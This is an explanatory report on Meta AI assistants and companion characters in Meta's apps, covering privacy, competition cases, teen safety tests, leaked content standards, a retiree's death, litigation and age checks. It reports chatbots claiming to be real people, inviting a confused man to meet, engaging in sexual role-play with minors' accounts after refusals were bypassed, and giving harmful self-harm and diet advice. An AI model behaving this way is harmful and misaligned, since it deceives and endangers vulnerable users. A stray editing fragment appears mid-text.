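The episode also complicates the comparison between built-in and standalone chatbots, because the leak happened in a standalone app but resulted from adding a social network's feed to it. City AM noted that the app connected directly to users' Facebook and Instagram profiles, which could make it easier to identify who had written an embarrassing post. A parent who steered a child from WhatsApp to the separate app in the summer of 2025 would have replaced the risk of a built-in assistant with the risk of a public feed.

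### What Meta can do with the conversations

The public feed showed people's chats to strangers. Most of what users tell Meta AI never appears there, but it can still spread further than they expect.

The AGCM found conflicting statements from Meta about whether it trained its models on WhatsApp users' questions. In a notice in the first chat with the assistant, Meta said it would not use the conversation to improve its AI. But its terms and policies led to a form for objecting to that use, and the form led to a privacy page where Meta said it did use people's interactions with its AI. The regulator tentatively read this to mean that Meta trained on what people wrote to the assistant unless they objected, but not on their private messages to other people. A competition authority had to piece this together from several pages, so few ordinary users will have managed it.

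Contract workers also read some of the conversations to improve Meta's AI. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) recounts Business Insider's interviews with four of them. They got the work through Alignerr, the company involved in Project Omni, and Outlier, a platform owned by the data firm Scale AI. They described users giving the chatbots real names, phone numbers and email addresses. Four accounts are too few to show how common this is. Human review is useful, since a developer that never looks at real conversations will miss many failures. But people type these details in the same app they use to write to friends, and may assume that the same privacy applies.

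Meta's privacy policy warned people not to share passwords, financial information or other sensitive material that they didn't want the AI to retain. Meanwhile, in January 2025, the company announced that Meta AI would remember certain details from one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger to make later answers "more useful and relevant to you". Because the assistant works better the more it knows, people have a reason to ignore the warning.

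Advertising makes these details more valuable to a company like Meta. WhatsApp is free for ordinary users and, according to the AGCM, earns money from businesses that pay for extra services and from features that connect it to Meta's advertising system. In 2025 Meta also announced plans to show advertisements in the app. Chats with an assistant can be unusually useful for advertising. A "like" on a picture of a pram could come from a parent, a grandparent or a friend, but someone who asks which pram fits in the boot of a small car is probably about to buy one. Snap already used My AI conversations for advertising. Meta's planned link between its Muse agent and people's feeds would also connect an AI to the advertising system, although users would make that connection themselves.

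Advertising based on chats may show people offers they want, and Meta already infers a good deal from what they view and click. But in a conversation, people may also explain the reason for a purchase, such as a diagnosis or a divorce, which they would never have put in a post. People who reach the assistant through a search bar are also less likely to have thought about how their chats might be used than those who downloaded an app and read its terms.

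### The competition cases over WhatsApp

Competition authorities have gone further against Meta AI's place in WhatsApp than anyone concerned with its safety, but their aim is to give rivals the same access to users. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, opened a case over the pre-installed assistant in July 2025. In October Meta announced that it would ban rival general-purpose assistants from the interface that businesses use to connect to WhatsApp. The AGCM widened its case and in December ordered Meta to suspend the new terms (*A576*, 2025). Outside Italy the ban took effect on 15 January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only assistant on the platform, according to the EU's competition commissioner in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026). Meta let rivals back in March for a fee, but the European Commission considered the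 fee so high that it amounted to the same ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta called it "regulatory overreach" that gave OpenAI and other large companies a paid product for nothing, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026). Italy had dropped its own case the day before because the Commission's now covered Italian territory, according to *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot* (Armellini, 2026). Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. On 20 October the Commission published its full decision, which rejected Meta's argument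 that technical pressures justified keeping rivals out, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The main investigation had not produced a final decision by then. The June order gives users more assistants to choose from, but it doesn't require Meta to let them remove Meta AI.

### The case for easy access

Meta's public case for putting AI into its apps is mostly about usefulness. It has described an assistant that learns what a person cares about and draws on "the people and places" in their life, which is easier for a company that already runs their social network. Users also don't have to find and install another app, and friends planning a trip can settle a question without leaving their conversation. People who would never have looked for a chatbot may find that one helps them write a difficult letter.

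Daily users rose 60% after Meta rebuilt the assistant, which offers some support for this view. Accidental taps don't easily explain the rise, because the icon was there before the rebuild. A simpler explanation is that a better model improved the answers, so people came back. But the figure covers people who use the assistant, so we can learn little from it about those who would rather not see it.

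Evidence about that second group is patchier. Users ignored the AI profiles for most of their existence and objected once they learned that more were coming. A few people in Facebook groups received false answers, and outsiders criticised the feature fiercely. Complaints come only from people annoyed enough to make them, so they aren't a reliable measure of what the average user thinks. Users who stay silent may be content or resigned. Researchers could run a fairer test by hiding the assistant from a random sample of users for some months. They could then compare how easily people with and without it found what they searched for and how often they contacted other users, and record whether those without it asked for it back.

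Even if such a test favoured Meta, it would justify some of the company's choices more than others. Many people never change their settings, so an assistant that is off by default would fail to reach some who would have liked it. That is a reason to show everyone the icon at first, but not to keep showing it to people who have tried to remove it, since they have already found the assistant and decided against it. The argument is weaker still for an AI that answers questions in a parents' group, where the person asking wanted to hear from other parents.

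## Companion characters on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp

The AI profiles that Meta removed in January 2025 had posted publicly but drew little attention. Companion characters talk to one person at a time in private messages, where no other user can see a bad reply and object. Reporters and campaigners have documented some of the worst failures of Meta's AI in these private chats, including sexual role-play with test accounts that gave a child's age and romantic messages that led a confused man to set out for New York.

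### Official characters, user-made characters and the assistant

text's source title if present, and there is none.
- The opening sentence stays because it separates Meta's own characters from those made by others.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Meta made some of the characters itself. In autumn 2023 it introduced Billie, "your ride-or-die older sister", with the face of the model and television personality Kendall Jenner. According to the Reuters investigation *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), Meta withdrew that version within a year but kept a variant on Facebook Messenger called Big sis Billie, pictured as a different dark-haired woman.

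Users make most of the characters, such as a grandmother who loves poodles, either from one of Meta's templates or from scratch. The characters run on the same technology as the Meta AI assistant, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). In effect, the user writes part of the instructions, while Meta supplies the model and sets the limits. Meta did more than host the characters, since it also approved them and recommended some as "popular".

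Meta's assistant, Meta AI, can also act as a companion. Users could ask it to play a role and choose a voice that Meta had licensed from a celebrity, such as Judi Dench or Kristen Bell, in deals worth up to seven figures. A rule that keeps teenagers away from characters is therefore not enough if the assistant will play a boyfriend on request.

On Instagram, companions appear among real accounts where people message their friends, according to *Meta AI*, a risk assessment for parents by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families. The characters have profile pictures, interests and life stories, and some send pictures of "themselves" or hold spoken conversations.

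Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that most people have fewer friends than they would like. He expects AI companions to add to people's social lives and thinks they "probably" won't replace human relationships. The Journal reported that product staff had tried to interest users in holiday planning, sport and history homework, but companionship remained the main use of the characters. It also reported that chatbots were not yet hugely popular among Meta's three billion users, so the assistant's total of more than a billion monthly users is a poor measure of how many people have a companion.

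### The Wall Street Journal's test accounts

The Journal investigated after people familiar with Meta's work described employees' worries about the chatbots. From January 2025, its testers posed as people of different ages and held hundreds of conversations with Meta AI and user-made characters over several months. Some used accounts with a registered age of 13. Some of these testers also began by stating their age and school grade, so Meta's systems had evidence from both the account and the messages that the user was a child.

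Meta AI still took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and it routinely made the user's youth part of the story. It did the same in the voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena with a user who said she was 14. The assistant often refused at first or changed the subject, for example to building a snowman, but testers regularly got past this by asking it to return to the previous scene.

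The Journal also reviewed user-made characters that Meta recommended as popular, and found that the vast majority would enter sexual scenarios with adults. Some presented themselves as children. In February the newspaper gave Meta transcripts of conversations with a sexualised child character, which was still available two months later.

A platform's knowledge of its users can make a character more convincing. In one test, a character posing as a high-school student told a reporter based in Oakland, California, that it came from Oakland too, then proposed meeting at a real cafe within six blocks of the reporter's location. The Journal says characters used biographical details from test accounts to steer conversations towards romance.

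Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative. A spokesman described the use as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The objection has some force, because these tests have the same limits as the tests of My AI. Meta could have used its own records to show how often real teenagers had such conversations, but the statements the Journal quoted contain no figures.

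The objection is weaker as a defence of the safeguards. One Meta employee had written in an internal note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even after a user said they were 13, whereas the spokesman spoke of people who "spend hours manipulating our products". Many teenagers are also curious about sex, so a company that admits 13-year-olds should expect some of them to test a chatbot this way.

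Meta changed its products anyway, as Fortune's *Meta changes AI chatbots after report* (2025) also reported. It gave accounts registered to teenagers a version of Meta AI that refused to go beyond kissing, and it sharply limited explicit conversations in the celebrity voices. Adults could still have romantic role-play, and in the days before publication the Journal found that Meta AI often allowed it even when users said they were underage. The new protection seems to have depended mainly on the age in the account, so a 13-year-old who had signed up as an adult could get the adult version and keep it after admitting their real age.

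The South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and officials from 27 other states wrote to Meta on 27 May. They asked whether it had removed safeguards to allow sexual or romantic role-play, and whether it would end such role-play for minors and with characters posing as minors. They relied on the Journal's account of the chatbots' behaviour and reported no tests of their own.

### Tests by ParentsTogether and Common Sense Media

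Two campaigning organisations ran their own tests in 2025. ParentsTogether Action's *Parent Advisory* describes a conversation in which a researcher posing as a 14-year-old told Meta AI her age and asked what to wear on a date with someone she had met online. The assistant replied that the date sounded "like a lovely evening". When she asked it to act out the date, it played a 24-year-old man, offered her wine, began a romantic encounter and approved of her lying to her parents.

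The question about clothes is harder to dismiss than the role-play, which the researcher requested and Meta could call contrived. The question was an ordinary request for advice, and a sensible adult would have asked who the date was. But this was one researcher's test, and the group published it while promoting an open letter to Meta with 18 other organisations.

Common Sense Media ran a wider test, raising a standard set of sensitive subjects from accounts with teenage ages on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the separate Meta AI app. Meta AI sometimes offered no crisis resources when a user disclosed self-harm. It helped plan a dangerous diet and, when prompted, joined in planning a suicide. Some companions claimed to be real people with families, and one told a tester it had seen her "in the hallway", as though they went to the same school.

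The assistant's memory made some of these failures worse. One test user said she had lost a dangerous amount of weight, loved her sister and liked history class. Meta AI saved the weight loss and her wish to lose more, but not her sister or the class. It then raised the harmful details again in later chats. Memory could have helped if Meta had used it to recognise a developing eating disorder and respond more carefully.

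Common Sense Media rated the product an unacceptable risk, told teenagers not to use it, and asked Meta to remove access for everyone under 18. It also wants lawmakers to require safety tests and make companies liable for harmful advice to children. A group with those aims has a reason to publish the worst replies, and it did not say how many conversations or failures there were. But it also reported that filters on sexual content for teenage accounts worked much better than before Meta's changes, though they still missed some role-play. It found that the assistant sometimes gave supportive answers about sexual orientation and gender identity.

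The assessment's verdict also covers the standalone app, which suggests that the underlying model and its safeguards caused many of the bad answers, whichever app people used. Common Sense Media did not report separate results for each app, so its tests can't show whether the assistant behaved worse in Instagram's inbox.

### The rules that Meta's staff used

In August 2025 Reuters published details of an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Jeff Horwitz wrote both this report and the Journal's earlier investigation, so the two are less independent than their different publishers might suggest. However, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine.

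The standards, which were more than 200 pages long, defined which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. Rules like these affect a model's behaviour indirectly. If people who grade replies mark a romantic answer to a child as acceptable, training is unlikely to discourage similar answers. Under the standards, an acceptable reply was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters report.

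The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. In his letter to Zuckerberg, Edward Markey (2025), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, found it odd that the document repeatedly gave examples involving children when Meta supposedly barred them from its platforms. He also noted that he had urged Meta in 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots.

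The standards may help explain why Meta's earlier fix was limited. After the Journal's tests, Meta AI's version for teenagers went no further than kissing. That ruled out explicit scenes but allowed romance, which the standards still permitted.

The document also barred Meta AI from giving definitive medical advice with phrases such as "I recommend". Yet the assistant could falsely tell someone that healing crystals were a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer, because Meta had "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". The standards barred hate speech but made an exception allowing the assistant to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. They did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users.

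According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. When Reuters asked about the standards, Meta removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called those passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta kept the provisions that permitted false information and romantic role-play with adults, and it declined to share the revised document. A representative also described the passages about children as hypotheticals rather than actual policy, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*.

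The mistake came with several worked examples, and staff from three parts of the company had approved the text, so it is harder to explain as an oversight, even in a 200-page document. Calling the examples hypothetical is also a weak defence, because people who train a chatbot use such examples to learn where the limits are.

Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies how platforms regulate speech, distinguished between a platform letting users post troubling material and producing it itself. Social networks have long defended themselves by pointing out that users write the posts. But when a companion character replies, Meta's model writes the words, even if a user invented the character.

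Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting for a series on Meta's chatbots and fraudulent advertisements (Ax, *Reuters wins beat reporting Pulitzer for Meta investigations*, 2026). The prize citation praised their reporting on Meta's "willingness to expose users, including children, to scams and AI manipulation" (Axios, *Who won the 2026 Pulitzer awards for journalism*, 2026).

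### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

The Reuters series also reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from Piscataway, New Jersey. Horwitz based the account on interviews with Wongbandue's family and the full transcript of his conversations with Big sis Billie.

Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017. He recovered physically, but his family said he never regained the concentration he needed to cook, even at home. Apart from his wife and children, his main social outlet was Facebook, and he often stayed up late writing to friends in Thailand there. By early 2025 he had periods of confusion and had got lost walking in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the earliest appointment was three months away.

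It is unclear how Wongbandue found Big sis Billie. His first message on Messenger was the single letter "T", apparently a typo, and the character responded. The whole exchange was about a thousand words long. At first he addressed Billie as a sister and invited her to visit. Billie's replies were flirtatious, and his daughter, Julie, said they ended with heart emojis. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused, but that he liked her. He never asked for romantic role-play. When the character professed more than sisterly love, he suggested they wait and meet first.

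Billie proposed meeting in person, and Wongbandue offered to be the one to travel. He repeatedly asked whether she was real, and one reply began "I'm REAL". The character then gave him a street address in New York, an apartment number and a door code, and asked whether to expect a kiss.

The screen contained signs that Billie was an AI. A notice at the top of the chat warned that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but Billie's first few messages pushed it out of sight. The letters "AI" stayed beneath the character's name in small type. A blue check mark, which Meta says is meant to show that a profile is authentic, also appeared beside the fictional character's profile picture.

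On 25 March Wongbandue packed a suitcase to visit a friend in New York. Linda objected that he no longer knew anyone there, and feared that someone was luring him there to rob him. She put Julie on the phone to talk him out of it, took him on an errand and finally hid his phone. His son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device.

He set off for the station at a jog at 8.45 p.m. About two miles away he fell near a car park at Rutgers University and injured his head and neck. He was not breathing when an ambulance arrived, and although doctors restored his pulse, he was brain dead. He died on 28 March after three days on life support. The death certificate gave the cause as "blunt force injuries of the neck".

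The family found the conversation the day after his fall, just above his chats with relatives and friends in Thailand. Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why its chatbots could claim to be real, but said that Big sis Billie was not Kendall Jenner and did not pretend to be her. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found Billie still flirting and suggesting a date at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

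### What the Messenger setting contributed

The transcript strongly suggests that the invitation led to the journey. The character supplied an address, and the family found no sign in his calls or texts of another friend in New York. The link to his death is less direct. He died from a fall while hurrying in the dark with a suitcase, and nobody can know whether he would have fallen on another errand.

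Messenger probably made Billie easier to believe, because Wongbandue talked to people he knew there and the character appeared in the same inbox. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Reuters that people have learned to treat direct messages as personal. She argued that placing chatbots there further encourages people to treat them as human. Messenger also made contact easy, since one mistyped letter was enough to start the conversation. With his difficulties, Wongbandue might never have installed a separate companion app.

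But nobody has tested that last possibility, and placement doesn't explain what the character wrote. The same character on its own website could have flirted with Wongbandue and given him an address. A Florida mother has also sued Character.AI, a standalone service that offers chatbot characters, alleging that one of them caused her 14-year-old son's suicide. The strongest criticism in Wongbandue's case is that Meta let the chatbot claim to be real, a choice it could have made differently on any platform. His daughter said that without that claim, he might not have believed a woman was waiting for him.

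A truthful answer when Wongbandue asked whether the chatbot was real would have been a more certain remedy than better labels. New York now requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. But Wongbandue's chat already opened with a notice, and a thousand-word exchange can end long before a second one is due.

Age checks wouldn't have protected him. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford University argued that anyone who is lonely may be vulnerable to AI companions. He worried that policymakers would focus too much on keeping children out.

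### Staff warnings and Zuckerberg's decisions

The Journal had traced the chatbots' behaviour partly to pressure from Meta's leadership. At the hacker conference Defcon in 2023, participants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was much harder to manipulate than its rivals', and also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset about excessive caution, according to people familiar with the episode. Meta later exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content, despite warnings that this would expose minors to such content.

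The same sources said Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to restrict companionship bots to older teenagers. In late 2024, after senior executives joined the lobbying, he agreed to bar accounts registered to teenagers from user-made characters. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards.

Some of the internal messages became public on 26 January 2026 in a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had brought against Meta. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) described them. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic AI characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block them because such a product "sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, wrote that he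 thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise, and worried that teenagers might come to use them mainly for sexual interactions.

Staff also wanted parents to be able to turn the feature off. In a March 2024 exchange, one employee wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls", but that the generative AI team's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision". The employees also discussed work on romance chatbots that Meta would open to users under 18.

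The filing contains no documents from Zuckerberg himself, only other people's accounts of what he wanted, and those accounts differ. In a February 2024 message, an employee wrote that Zuckerberg believed companions should not have explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and that adults should not have romances with characters under 18. According to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations.

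Meta accused the state of "cherry-picking documents" and said that even these showed Zuckerberg asking for limits. The state did choose what to file, and a fuller record might be more favourable to him. But the limits don't contradict the report that he rejected parental controls, since he could have wanted limits and still opposed those controls. If he did call for limits in February 2024, the Journal's later findings are harder to excuse, because Meta had still not enforced them a year later, when the assistant took part in explicit role-play with 13-year-olds' accounts and adults could find sexualised characters posing as children.

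Meta announced plans for parental controls over AI characters in October 2025 and paused teenagers' access to the characters in January 2026, days before the filing became public. It told Engadget that parents had "long been able to see" whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram, but Common Sense Media had told parents that they could neither monitor nor block the conversations. Knowing that a child has talked to an AI is useful, but staff had asked for parents to be able to switch it off.

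### The $942 million judgment

New Mexico's case went to trial a week after the filing became public and ended in August 2026 with orders for Meta to pay a total of $942 million. The orders concerned Facebook and Instagram much more broadly than the chatbots discussed in the publicized internal messages.

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the rights of the general public. *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing on the case by the New Mexico Department of Justice, lists the main allegations as deceptive safety claims, recommendations that steered children towards harm, missing age checks and addictive design, and does not include chatbots among them.

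In March 2026, a jury decided the first claim, finding 75,000 violations of the state's consumer-protection law and imposing the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on the nuisance claim and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health, including $420 million for treatment. In October, New Mexico won a separate $25 billion judgment over privacy and content moderation on Facebook, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

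Chatbots take up only four of the 201 numbered paragraphs in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). One describes expert testimony that adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised interactions. The other three lead to an order requiring Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults from using them to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor.

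The judge's reasoning also applies to Meta's complaint that the Journal's tests were contrived. He wrote that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how adolescents evade its safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that people didn't use chatbots as intended. He considered such misuse "reasonably expected", a standard under which a company can't dismiss determined teenagers as unlikely users.

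Torrez counted the chatbot limits among the most important parts of the ruling, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). For now, the limits protect only children in New Mexico and have no deadline, as PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported, and Meta said it would appeal.

The judge also excluded WhatsApp from all his orders because it doesn't recommend strangers or content to its users. That reasoning makes sense for a case built largely on recommendations that connected children with predators, but less so for chatbots, which can harm a user without introducing them to anyone. The orders don't cover a teenager in New Mexico who talks to Meta AI on WhatsApp, although Common Sense Media's testers had included WhatsApp when they concluded that the assistant was unsafe for teenagers.

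## Age checks, parental controls and rules for minors

The New Mexico judge ordered Meta to keep its chatbots from having romantic conversations with under-18s, which Meta can do only if it knows who is under 18. Most of the company's own protections for teenagers also depend on knowing users' ages. Several also work only if a parent has turned on supervision, a setting that links the parent's account to the child's.

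### Meta's changes since the summer of 2025

In late August 2025, two weeks after Reuters published the internal standards, Meta said it was training its AI not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and to point them to expert help instead. On 17 October it announced controls that would let parents block a particular AI character, turn off private chats with all characters, and see the topics their child raised. Parents would not be able to turn off Meta AI, the general assistant, which Meta wanted to keep available for information and schoolwork.

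On 23 January 2026, before it had released the controls for characters, Meta announced that teenagers would lose access to the characters until it had built a new version with those controls. The pause covered accounts with a teenage birth date and accounts Meta suspected belonged to teenagers. Teenagers could still use the assistant. Meta does not appear to have brought the characters back for teenagers by early December 2026.

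Despite the pause, a teenager can still ask Meta AI to play a boyfriend, as testers did in 2025. Whether it refuses now depends on its training.

In April, Meta began showing parents which topics their teenagers raise with Meta AI. The new tab, described in *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026), lists topics from the past seven days on Facebook, Messenger and Instagram, with each app shown separately. It includes topics the assistant declined to discuss, which is sensible because a refused question may be the one a parent most needs to know about.

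The list of topics that Meta shows parents is coarse. According to Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, the list includes at most ten topics a week and may omit prompts that are very short or lack context. If a teenager raises one category within a topic, the parent sees every category in that topic. "Health and Wellbeing" includes fitness, physical health and mental health, so a question about training for a 10-kilometre run and one about depression would look the same.

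Meta handles suicide and self-harm separately from other topics. In July it began alerting supervising parents when a teenager's chat with the assistant suggests a risk of either, according to its announcement, *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*. It was also building a way to alert first responders when someone appears to be in imminent danger, and using feedback from more than 75 clinicians to improve the assistant's replies. The alerts include links to support and went first to parents using Instagram's supervision tools in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*. The assistant already directed these teenagers to helplines and encouraged them to talk to a trusted adult.

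A dedicated AI system flags worrying chats, and people review each one before Meta sends an alert, according to a company statement carried by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). When a teenager's intention is unclear, Meta alerts the parent anyway and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary. Human review should remove the most obvious mistakes, such as an alert about an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, but it can't catch worrying chats that the AI system missed.

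In October Meta extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that parents can see the topics a teenager discusses but not the conversations. They can also move the teenager from the default setting, which Meta modelled on film ratings for viewers aged 13 and over, to a stricter one called Limited Content. The tools are available worldwide, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026). A parent who steers a child towards that app therefore gives up less oversight than before. Neither the April list nor the October extension included WhatsApp, although Meta says that is where most people use the assistant.

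### How Meta estimates age

A birth date typed at sign-up is weak evidence of a user's age. In 2022 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, reported that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an account that gave their age as 18 or over. Many had probably lied when they were younger to get past a minimum age of 13. A child who claims to be 13 at age 10 will be listed as 18 at age 15.

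Platforms try to find these accounts by estimating age from what people do. In 2022, Meta described a method that trains a model on signals such as birthday greetings ("happy 16th!"), the age a person gave on another linked app, and the accounts and posts they interact with. Staff estimate the ages of a sample of users from similar clues, and Meta checks the model's answers against theirs. A company with a new standalone chatbot can estimate age only from the conversation, though people often mention clues such as a teacher or an exam.

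Meta uses age estimation to find children under 13, whose accounts it removes, and 13-to-17-year-olds who gave an adult birth date, whom it places in teen accounts. On 9 November 2026, it expanded its detection of teenagers on Instagram and said it would use the technology more on Facebook and Threads (Holt, 2026, *Meta is expanding AI age detection for Instagram teen accounts*). The expansion is worldwide, according to MobileSyrup's *Meta AI age detection feature is going global* (2026).

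A user flagged as a teenager gets the teenage version of the assistant and cannot use AI characters. The user can ask to change back, but Meta has generally required anyone moving from a teenage age to an adult one to prove their age with either an identity document or a video selfie, from which the British company Yoti estimates age.

Meta does not appear to have published error rates for its behavioural model. Accuracy figures are available for software that estimates age from faces, which is a different task. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated six such programs. The most accurate had an average error of 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 years for the best program tested on the same photographs a decade earlier. An error of three years is enough for a 17-year-old to be classified as an adult.

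### Missed teenagers and misclassified adults

Every detector of this kind misses some teenagers and mistakes some adults for teenagers. A company can reduce one error by accepting more of the other, as an example with invented figures shows.

Suppose 100 million accounts in one country have adult birth dates, but 4 million of them belong to teenagers. On a cautious setting, the detector finds 60% of the teenagers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the adults, while on a sensitive setting it finds 80% and wrongly flags 2%.

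| Invented figures | Cautious setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers found | 2.4 million | 3.2 million |
| Teenagers missed | 1.6 million | 800,000 |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 480,000 | 1.92 million |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 17% | 38% |

The sensitive setting finds 800,000 more teenagers and inconveniences 1.44 million more adults. More than a third of its flags are wrong, even though it is right about 98% of adults, because there are 24 times as many adults as teenagers in the pool. If *p* is the share of accounts that belong to teenagers, *d* the share of teenagers found and *f* the share of adults wrongly flagged, the share of flags that are wrong is:

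*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

The share of wrong flags rises as the number of teenagers with false birth dates falls. With 2 million of them instead of 4 million, and the same sensitive setting, 55% of the flags would be wrong. A company that advertises a detector as "98% accurate" has therefore told its users very little. They would need both error rates, preferably broken down by age. The mistakes will cluster around the eighteenth birthday because 17-year-olds and 19-year-olds follow many of the same accounts.

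The right setting for an age check depends on the harm each kind of error does. A 13-year-old whom the check misses gets the adult assistant, which in the 2025 tests could mean sexual role-play. An adult flagged by mistake must either accept blander answers or prove their age. If the check controls only a chatbot, missing a child is the worse error, which favours the sensitive setting. Meta could also reduce the burden on adults by applying the stricter rules on romance to any account whose age is in doubt, without asking for a document or restricting anything else.

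Adults wrongly flagged as minors lose more when the same flag controls more of the app. In August 2026 Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from American states and territories, agreeing to a default two-hour daily limit for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta also promised stronger technology for finding both under-13s and older teenagers who gave an adult birth date. According to PPC Land (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the agreement on 26 August and it took effect the next day, giving Meta six months to change its products. After those changes, a 22-year-old whom the model misclassifies as 17 may lose access to Instagram overnight as well as to the adult chatbot.

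The settlement leaves a gap for AI. It exempts direct messages from the time limit and the night block so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family, and Meta AI is available in the same inboxes. If chats with it count as direct messages, a teenager could still talk to the assistant at one in the morning, when Meta has blocked the feed and few friends are awake to reply.

### The European Commission's guidelines

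Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms accessible to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to do this, which fit built-in assistants more closely than any other rule. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them as a benchmark when it judges whether a platform has complied with Article 28.

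In its guidelines, the Commission advises companies not to activate AI chatbots on their platforms automatically for minors, and not to encourage or entice minors to use them. Companies should also warn children, in language they can understand, that talking to an AI differs from talking to a person and that its answers may be wrong.

This advice concerns where a platform places a chatbot as much as what the chatbot says. A platform could still fall short by pushing a chatbot at children, even if all its answers were appropriate. Snapchat's decision to pin My AI above a child's friends and the "Ask Meta AI" prompt in a search bar both encourage use, which is hard to reconcile with the advice.

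The Commission also rejects self-declared birth dates for age assurance. It accepts age estimation for services with moderate risks and wants stricter verification for pornography and gambling. Its guidelines cover platforms that spread users' content to the public and don't naturally extend to private messaging, so they may not apply to an assistant in a WhatsApp chat even though they would apply to the same assistant on Instagram.

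### California's SB 243

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, defined by what they can do. They are AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, bots in video games that can discuss only the game, and certain voice-controlled speakers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

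Under this definition, Meta's characters are plainly companions. My AI, which keeps "memories" of its users, probably is one too. Meta AI is more debatable, but it remembers personal details and can play a role. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, Meta would struggle to avoid it by calling Meta AI an assistant. A summary above Google's search results would not be a companion, and the customer-service exclusion should cover a shop's AI agent on WhatsApp as long as the agent sticks to the shop's business.

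Operators must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and publish it. They must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also:

- tell the user that they are talking to an AI
- remind them at least every three hours, in a continuing conversation, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable measures to prevent it from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct

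A person injured by violations can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, even if enforcement isn't a priority for an attorney general.

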